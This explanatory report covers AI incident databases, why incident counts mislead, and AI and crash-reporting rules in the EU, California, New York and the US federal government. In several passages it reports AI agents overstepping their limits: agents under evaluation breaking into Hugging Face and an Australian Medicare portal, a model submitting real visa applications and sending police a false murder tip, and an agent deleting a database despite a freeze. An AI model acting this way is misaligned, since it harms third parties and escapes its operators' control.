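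Incident counts also depend on definitions. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases in 2026, AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards. AIM's total was therefore about six times AIID's without hazards and about ten times with them. Of the nine entries that the OECD listed for December 2, 2026, six were hazards, and five of those six were warnings rather than events.

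The databases also count different units. AIM adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate entries. A death, the family's lawsuit and the verdict could therefore count as three incidents in AIM, whereas AIID's editors would put them in one record. A single AIM entry can also cover many incidents. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for example, is one entry about another organisation's tally of more than 300 incidents in July.

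Mengesha and colleagues showed how much this can distort a trend. They searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

AIID's yearly totals are steadier, but they change as editors add older cases, so the most recent year's total is too low at first. TechRound (2026) reported 346 incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford's count. At least 37 of the records AIID added between May and July 2026 concern events from 2025, so that year's total has probably grown again.

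### A simple model of the count

Three things determine how many incidents a database records:

recorded incidents = real events × chance that someone reports an event publicly × chance that the database enters a reported event

Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful events in each of two years. In the first year, journalists and others report 20% of them, and the database's editors enter 25% of those, which makes 50 records. In the second year, newspapers assign more reporters to AI, and the database's editors get a better search tool. Now 25% of the events are reported and the editors enter 40% of those, which makes 100 records. The number of records has doubled although the number of harmful events is the same.

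Incident counts can also hide an increase in real events. If events doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 but the press lost interest and reported 10% of them instead of 20%, it would report 200 both times, and a database built from press reports would show no increase.

Mengesha and colleagues identify six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and disclose it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and judge that it fits their definition. If 80% of cases passed each step, 26% would be recorded; if 90% did, 53% would be. Small improvements at every step could therefore double the count even if the number of harms stayed the same.

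### What AIID's recent growth shows

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton 2026) listed 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026, and the roundup for June and July 2025 listed just over 60. These totals aren't directly comparable because the first covers three months and the second covers two. The table gives monthly rates for both roundups, those in between, and the one that preceded them.

| Roundup | New incident numbers | Average per month |
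|---|---|---|
| Atherton, April and May 2025 | More than 80 | About 40 |
| Atherton, June and July 2025 | More than 60 | About 30 |
| Atherton, August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| Atherton, November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| Atherton, February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| Atherton, May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |

The monthly rate in the latest period was about 60% higher than in June and July 2025, but only about 20% higher than in April and May 2025. Growth has continued since, and the AI Incident Database had reached number 1828 by mid-November 2026, or about 60 new numbers a month since the end of July.

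The counts are also based on the date AIID added each record, and many of the events happened earlier. At least 78 of the 148 records added from May to July 2026 have an incident date before May, and one of those incidents dates from 2020.

At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election, then searched back through the local press for cases that foreign media had missed. He also researched robotaxis and older chatbot cases. He warns readers not to treat these clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

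Atherton's research made AIID more likely to record a reported event. Real events may also have become more common, and journalists may have reported a larger share of them. The figures can't separate these explanations, or show how much of any real increase came from wider use of AI and how much from more dangerous products. AIID could narrow the possibilities by searching the same sources with the same terms every quarter and publishing those results separately from its other research.

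### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate of harm. For that, researchers also need a denominator, such as the number of conversations, miles or medical consultations in which something could have gone wrong.

Suppose one company's note-taking software is responsible for six recorded dosing errors in three million consultations, and a rival's for two in 200,000. The first product's recorded error rate is two per million consultations and the rival's is ten per million, so a hospital that compared only the counts would probably buy the worse product.

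Usage figures are seldom public. Government registers may list an agency that uses a product without showing how often the agency uses it, and companies rarely publish usage by task.

Dividing incidents by an available figure, such as the number of users, can also mislead if that figure doesn't count the people exposed to the harm. AIID's yearly total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 300 million in January 2025 to 850 million that December, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. The slower growth in incidents doesn't show that AI became safer per user, because 179 of the 346 incidents in TechRound's report involved deepfakes, whose victims may never have used AI themselves. The right denominator for deepfake scams would be the number of people whom scammers targeted, which nobody knows.

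The OECD offers a different ratio, incidents as a share of all AI news. It notes on AIM's website that this share has fallen, although incidents seem to be getting more media attention. The ratio partly corrects for the growth in AI coverage and is a useful check on the idea that AI news has simply become more negative.

Dividing incidents by AI news stories does not give a rate of harm, because the number of stories is a poor substitute for how much AI is used. Suppose incidents rise from 300 to 450 while AI stories of all kinds rise from 20,000 to 45,000, mainly because of company launches and investments. The incident share then falls from 1.5% to 1%, even though the number of incidents has risen by 50%.

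A theme's share of incident coverage can also change without a matching change in harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and finds that some have taken a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others have come and gone. A theme can lose share just because another one grew faster, so a falling share for privacy, for example, would not mean fewer privacy violations.

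### Which harms get recorded

The evidence suggests that databases miss some kinds of harm much more than others. Their totals would then be too low, and their breakdowns by kind of harm would be inaccurate.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used the risk domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository to compare English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It found that the mix of AI risks covered differed between countries and, within the United States, with the outlets' political leaning. A database that relies mainly on American news will therefore tend to reflect what American editors find important. The study did not cover news in other languages, where the differences may be larger.

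AIID's work in Kosovo best illustrates the language problem. Kosovo accounted for a tenth of the world's newly recorded AI incidents, and the only obvious reasons are an election and an editor who searched for incidents there. Similar searches in other small countries would probably find many more. Atherton had already searched news and fact-checking services across the Balkans that spring and found medical scams from 2024 that AIID had missed.

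Mengesha and colleagues also expect large differences by sector and type of harm. A fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates is very likely to enter a database. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is very unlikely to, since each victim sees only a refusal and may never learn that AI was involved. These are reasoned judgements, because nobody has a full list of harms to test them against. AIID's batch from May to July 2026 fits the pattern, with 27 records about scams and impersonation but only five about employment, pricing and profiling. Scams may be more common, but their victims also know that something happened to them.

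Incident counts can be far higher where companies have to report. US regulators received 1,021 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems in 2025, almost three times AIID's total for all AI incidents that year. Most of the crashes damaged property rather than people, and some reports may describe the same crash, but the comparison shows how much voluntary collection can miss.

### Asking a narrower question

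Mengesha and colleagues, who include AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, propose replacing the general question about AI harm with narrow ones that researchers can answer separately. Their SORT framework defines each question by four elements:

- Subject: who or what is at risk
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm
- Risk event: the harm to count
- Timeframe: the period to compare

One question covered conversations between US users and chatbots (subject) in which the user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm (opportunity). The researchers estimated how many times the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it (risk event) each calendar year (timeframe).

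Analysts then estimate the amount of harm and the amount of exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm. They use direct measurements if these exist, then combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range covers more than a hundredfold difference, they decline to give an estimate. Dividing harm by exposure shows which of four categories fits:

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure |
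|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or level | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or level |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or level |
| Receding | Falling or level | Falling |

In the chatbot case, exposure rose from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of harmful responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, which the researchers classed as "mitigating". That label is easy to misread because the estimated number of harmful responses still grew by two-thirds. After allowing for uncertainty in their figures, they gave "mitigating" a probability of 59%, "escalating" 10%, and no clear classification 32%.

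Even 59% may be too high. The researchers had no direct count of harmful responses, so they estimated the number of relevant conversations from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied that number by the share of bad answers OpenAI's models gave in the company's own tests of difficult conversations, and assumed other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. The estimated fall in the rate therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's reported improvement, applied to the whole market. If companion apps popular with teenagers improved less, the estimate would not show it.

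The result for automated vehicles is stronger because crash reports are compulsory and some mileage figures exist. Crashes nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

The researchers could not answer other questions, such as how often AI-enabled cyberattacks led to data breaches at large financial firms. In Verizon's yearly reports, confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in who supplied data to Verizon, and no source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Deepfake scams couldn't be classified either, because attackers don't publish how many people they target. This is a serious limit, since scams are among the most common incidents in AIID.

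### Which uses of the counts survive

Incident counts can still give a minimum number of reported cases once researchers have removed duplicates and general articles. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and found that even a minimum would help government staff assess risks and decide what to research next.

A sudden cluster of incidents can also be a good reason to investigate. In the roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton noted a group of cases in which AI agents deleted files or databases, or otherwise mishandled delegated work. A company could reasonably check its backups before giving an agent access to its live data, even though those records don't show that agents fail more often than before.

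Trends are more useful when the category is narrow and the method of collection stays the same. If a database misses half of all cases in each of two years, the percentage change between them will still be right. AIID's changing searches and the new classification method the OECD introduced for AIM in November 2024 make it doubtful that their overall totals miss the same share of cases each year. Rankings of companies or countries are even less reliable, because a famous company attracts more reporters and a large one has more users. A buyer comparing two vendors' incident counts should ask both how often customers use their products before drawing any conclusion.

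## What must AI companies report to governments?

Some failures, such as those during a company's own tests, never reach the press because only the company can see them. Laws in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York require companies to report some of these failures. In October 2026, the White House also told companies to disclose incidents. But the laws cover only very serious events, and the public has learned about most of this year's cases of AI agents misbehaving in other ways.

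### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report under two articles. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice fills in the details of Article 55. A company that doesn't follow the code must show that it complies in another adequate way.

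The table's entries for the amended Act come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and those for the code come from a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The entries for the two state laws come from Sidhu and colleagues, except New York's deadline, which comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS.

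| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can the public read the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | "Serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority in the country where it happened, which informs the Commission | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Provider of one of the largest models | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No; the Act's confidentiality rules apply |
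| California, SB 53 | Developer of one of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | No; combined figures from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer of one of the most advanced models | Same as California | 72 hours | New York State | Not yet in force |

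### What is serious enough to report

In the EU, an incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses don't count.

Suppose an AI system that controls traffic lights shows green to crossing traffic and causes a fatal crash. Road traffic is on the Act's high-risk list, so the system's provider would have to report the crash to the authority in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause, and no later than ten days after it or, where applicable, the city using the system learns of the crash. The first report can be incomplete.

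The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately.

If hiring software broke EU discrimination law, the provider would normally have 15 days to report it. This part of the definition covers much more than physical accidents, but companies may seldom report incidents under it. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, and the provider may not see whom its customers hire.

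Article 73 would probably not cover the hospital's note-taking software, even if a wrong dose killed a patient, because the software is unlikely to count as high-risk. For AI that is itself a medical device, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights law, because separate medical device rules cover injuries.

The company that developed the note-taker's underlying model might have to report the death under Article 55, but it would first have to learn about the death. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to give users and downstream developers a way to report incidents, and to monitor news stories, research papers and incident databases. A public record in the AI Incident Database (AIID) could therefore lead to a confidential report to the AI Office.

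That report would contain much more than the public record. According to the Future of Life Institute, it must include the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the company's corrections and an analysis of the root cause. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

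California's definition is narrower in most respects. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
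- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth kind of incident includes events that have not yet hurt anyone. Under the first kind, a developer does not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights unless someone was injured.

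An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied reporting to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, so developers can apply the same test in both states, but New York's reporting deadline is much shorter.

### Which EU duties already apply

Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2, 2026.

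The start date of Article 73 is less clear. Like the duty to register, the article is outside the sections that the 2026 amendments postponed, so on a literal reading it took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission also gave August 2026 as the start date when it published draft guidance and a reporting form, but it wrote those before the amendments.

Most providers of high-risk systems probably don't have to report anything yet, because the definition of a high-risk system doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most systems already in use are either exempt or have until 2030 to comply. The EU's register will fill slowly for the same reasons.

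Two other details support this reading. The amendments give the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, which would be odd if lawmakers expected that monitoring to begin in 2026. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas also describes the new dates as applying to high-risk systems in general. Still, the Act could be much clearer, and a cautious provider might choose to report a death anyway.

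The EU currently requires reporting for the largest AI models, but probably not for most of the products built on them. For example, if hiring software with a serious fault rejects thousands of applicants in 2026, its provider probably has no duty under the AI Act to report it to anyone.

### What Washington asked for in October 2026

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI companies to report incidents, but the Trump administration began asking for reports in October 2026.

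On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's public website. The next day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, issued a statement to all AI companies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement in full. In it, the task force tells companies to disclose incidents "immediately", repair any harm and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat, and calls this process "not optional".

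Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. It also does not define an incident, and it cites no statute, only a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. It is therefore weaker than SB 53, although it covers many more events. Companies may still take it seriously, since the government is an important customer and could create difficulties for them in other ways. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

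*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported the start of the task force's work on October 16. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

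The day after that meeting, the federal government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The practices run from preparation to reporting, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

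NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" (SI), the administration's term for advanced AI. It defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

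The agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed even when the instructions came from an attacker who planted them in a web page. Such an attack is therefore not primarily a control incident, though it may be a cybersecurity incident. An event can be both, because a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target (a computer system or its information) and a control incident by its source (the AI system).

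This definition gives quite different results from the laws when applied to the cases from earlier sections. Replit's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database would probably qualify because the agent ignored an explicit freeze, yet it meets none of California's four conditions. The note-taker that writes "fifty" for "five" would not qualify, because it only did its assigned task badly. The federal practices therefore help little with ordinary product errors, even fatal ones.

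The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This seems broader than AIID's definition. If an agent tries to reach a forbidden network and the company's own firewall stops it, AIID's editors would usually leave the event out because the safeguard worked. The federal agencies could count it, since the attempt may reveal a weakness in the other controls.

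According to Hoefer, the document provides channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, NSA and CISA. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and analyse root causes. Investigators of the Replit deletion would have needed these records. But the agencies leave each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, so two companies could rate the same event differently. They list severity scoring as an area for future work.

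Much of the system is unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November 2 bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists sharing incident information as a subject for future work.

### H.R. 9333

Deborah Ross, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) in the U.S. House on June 18, 2026, with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. The bill would direct NIST, in consultation with CISA, to set up a programme through which people could voluntarily report AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. According to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, it also supports common definitions, technical standards and a national database.

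The House Science Committee approved the bill without opposition in June, but it appears to have stalled since then. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

AIID's founder, McGregor, welcomed the bill. He pointed out that the EU and California require reports only of the most serious cases, and that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute AI incident data on a large scale. He expects the bill's definitions and thresholds to be politically difficult. Governments are used to collecting information about security flaws, but a government record of harm could help people sue the companies responsible.

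H.R. 9333 would not require anyone to report, so it would probably share some of AIID's gaps. Its main advantage would be a federal agency's staff and authority. A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal incident-reporting duties but would also override state incident-reporting rules, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### How the rules handled the Hugging Face breach

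In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being evaluated broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in was one of the year's best-known AI incidents, so it is a fair test of the reporting rules.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The state's definition of a reportable incident suggests why. Nobody was reported killed or injured, so the clause on loss of control did not apply, and the damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe. The clause on deception comes closer, but it requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. New York's law uses the same definition, so it would probably have given the same result if it had been in force.

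SB 53 has a serious weakness, which is that a developer can lose control of its agents, and those agents can break into another company, without the developer having to tell the state. Legislators had reasons to set a high threshold, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the important ones. But a breach of this size is not trivial, and the state could have learned from it before anyone was hurt.

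OpenAI notified EU authorities, but it may have done so as a precaution rather than because it had to. The breach would count as a serious incident only if it fit one of the four kinds of harm, of which serious harm to property seems the most likely. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the exclusion covers a laboratory test that unexpectedly reaches a real company's computers.

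GovAI points out that even after a notification, the EU doesn't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The investigations that followed the breach were voluntary and limited. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered, so GovAI proposes changing the rules.

The breach would have counted as a control incident under the federal practices if they had existed in July, because the agents went well beyond their task. Under the practices, companies should notify both the government and the affected parties of such an incident, but the practices are not legally binding.

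### What companies disclose without a legal duty

AI companies have started to publish accounts of their own agents' misbehaviour. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. Curi and colleagues noticed that these posts had become more frequent in the preceding weeks.

Anthropic published a report on October 9 about actions its models had taken without instructions during testing. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

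In another case from the report, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July about an unsolved murder. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police found out in early October. According to Hoefer, the police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and the legal deadlines generally start when a company becomes aware of an incident rather than when it happens. Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline in the Philadelphia case, even though the police had had a false murder tip since the summer. For the first visa application, about four months passed between the event and its discovery.

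A shorter legal deadline would have made little difference in either case. The federal practices recommend better monitoring, which would have helped, but SB 53's deadline gives companies no extra reason to look for problems. It could even discourage them from looking, since they don't have to report a failure that nobody has discovered.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". The two dates don't show how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting. To distinguish them, an incident record needs separate fields for when an event happened, when the company noticed it and when it told the people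 affected. AIID's core fields include only the date of the incident.

Voluntary reports can also leave out important details. Curi and colleagues found that Anthropic's report confirmed several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia, but did not go into detail about the other government agencies involved. A State Department official, not the report, supplied the number and dates of the visa applications.

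Like other incident counts, the number of cases a company publishes is a poor guide to its safety. OpenAI's 19 published cases may partly reflect closer monitoring or more willingness to publish.

### Which reports outsiders can read

Anyone can read the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, and AIID's editors can use them as sources. Compulsory reports are much harder to see, because the authorities don't have to publish them, and California keeps developers' individual reports out of public records. GovAI notes that the public learned about the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that rogue agents had breached.

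The EU's reporting articles don't require the authorities to publish even the number of reports they receive. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised, combined information. The summary should give a total, but it won't name the products, so a hospital or a bank could not use it to check a supplier.

Keeping reports confidential has benefits. A detailed report might reveal how to attack a system, and a company may be more honest if its rivals and opponents in court can't read what it writes. However, outsiders can't compare confidential reports with published ones. For example, they know that OpenAI told the EU about Hugging Face, but they can't check whether its account to regulators matches its public one.

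## What have mandatory crash and medical-device databases achieved?

Two American agencies require companies to report failures of named products, and both can act on what they learn. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports on automated driving since 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on medical devices for decades, and some of these devices now contain AI. The crash reports have led to investigations, a recall and penalties, but the device reports have revealed much less about AI.

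### What companies must report about crashes

NHTSA collects the crash reports under its Standing General Order, which applied to 106 named companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The list includes carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia, but not drivers or dealers.

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person must keep watching the road. A crash is reportable only if the system was in use at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The table gives the current thresholds from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

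| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
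| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting deadline starts when the company receives notice, which can come from a news article, a lawsuit or an unverified complaint, so the company can't wait to report until it has decided whether its software was at fault. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

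Anyone can download the reports. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, they include the company, the vehicle's make, model and year, the month of the crash, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit and a written narrative. The agency adds an identifier that links reports of the same crash, which makes duplicates easier to remove than in a collection of news stories.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the driving software version, whether the vehicle was in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are probably the most useful fields for understanding why a crash happened.

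*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports and redacts 99.9% of its narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Lambert, who writes for the trade site Electrek, has been matching Tesla's fatal crashes to local news stories by place, vehicle and time. Reporters can recover some of the missing detail this way, but NHTSA already has the full text.

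### How the order has changed

NHTSA adopted the current version of the order in June 2025. It dropped the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes, and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed and monthly reports from companies that had no crashes. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, criticised the narrower scope and said the new version did little about underreporting.

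In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was for now. It rejected requests to collect data on near misses and total mileage, mainly because of the extra work for companies. One commenter wanted to exempt driver-assistance systems altogether, but NHTSA replied that reports on these systems had informed numerous investigations. The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking roughly two hours.

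The reporting duty lasts only three years from April 2025, but NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would make the duty more permanent.

### From ten crash reports to a recall

The clearest case of the database leading to a safety fix involves Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) lists the prompt for the investigation as "SGO Report Review", meaning a review of reports under the Standing General Order.

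NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise in December 2022 because the company's cars seemed to brake too hard and sometimes stopped in traffic. It then demanded data from Cruise and five other operators. Cruise's records contained 7,632 hard-braking events, some of which were appropriate. NHTSA concluded that the cars had contributed to ten reported crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user.

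In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software on its whole US fleet. The company said its cars could brake unexpectedly if they misjudged the path of someone close behind. It updated the software and gave NHTSA data showing less hard braking, and the agency closed the case.

The crash reports revealed a problem, but NHTSA had to use its legal powers to get the thousands of other records that showed how often the cars braked hard. The process also took 20 months, which is slow for a software fault on public roads.

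### A recall with several causes

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Two weeks later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2023), the agency acted on two crash reports and two other incidents it found in videos posted online.

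Cruise recalled 950 cars on November 7, but for a different fault. The update was meant to stop a car from pulling over after a collision when it should stay still. On the original question, NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) reports that the agency reviewed five collisions with pedestrians and found that the car had tried to avoid each one. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

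The database was only partly responsible for this result. Fortune (2024) reported that California had already revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and that the company had suspended driverless service nationwide. Cruise would probably have had to fix the software even without the federal database.

### Penalties for an incomplete report

Cruise's first report on the October crash left out the dragging, as did its second report eight days later. The company described the dragging to the database only in its third report, on November 3.

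NHTSA didn't need the database to discover the omission. Cruise tried to show officials a video the morning after the crash, but the part showing the dragging failed to play. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company gave the agency the full video later that day, before filing its first report.

The order still mattered because it required companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, so leaving out the dragging was itself a violation. Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also had to give NHTSA regular reports on its software updates, traffic violations and mileage in each postal area. When Cruise checked its older reports, it found four more that needed extra detail.

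Federal prosecutors then brought a criminal case, which ended in a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which they could still prosecute Cruise if it broke the terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The fine is small for a company backed by General Motors, but the admission of a crime probably got the attention of other companies' lawyers.

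### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA found a different reporting failure at Tesla through the database itself. In August 2025 it opened an audit after noticing that many of Tesla's reports were about crashes from several months earlier or more. Most of those reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

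The agency could spot the delays because it had the dates of each crash and each report. It still had to ask when Tesla first received notice, since a report filed months after a crash isn't necessarily late.

Missing reports are harder to find. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked Tesla why it had not reported the crash. NHTSA also demanded a history of system failures and warned of fines for an incomplete answer. Tesla replied in November and, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of the answer secret.

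The order also misses dangerous driving that hasn't yet caused a crash. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the review began with a petition that linked to three videos rather than with a report in the database.

### Why crash counts can't rank companies

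Tesla's 85% share of driver-assistance reports is also not adjusted for miles driven, which NHTSA doesn't collect under the order. Lambert believes Tesla's cars have driven more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's.

Carmakers also differ in how many crashes they learn about. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while others send little or nothing, so the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that driver assistance was on. If two equally safe fleets each had 100 reportable crashes, a manufacturer with good data links might report 95 and its rival 20. Ranking them by reported crashes would make the manufacturer with better data look less safe.

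NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and says it is not designed for comparing technologies. Such comparisons require miles driven and a fair baseline. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, combined Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA with the company's mileage. They estimated that its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes per mile with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities.

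The study is much more informative than a count of crashes, but serious crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Waymo employees co-wrote it, although outsiders can check the crash reports it used. Its method would be harder to apply to driver assistance, because drivers tend to use it on easier roads and may take over just before a crash.

### Matching a medical device to its reports

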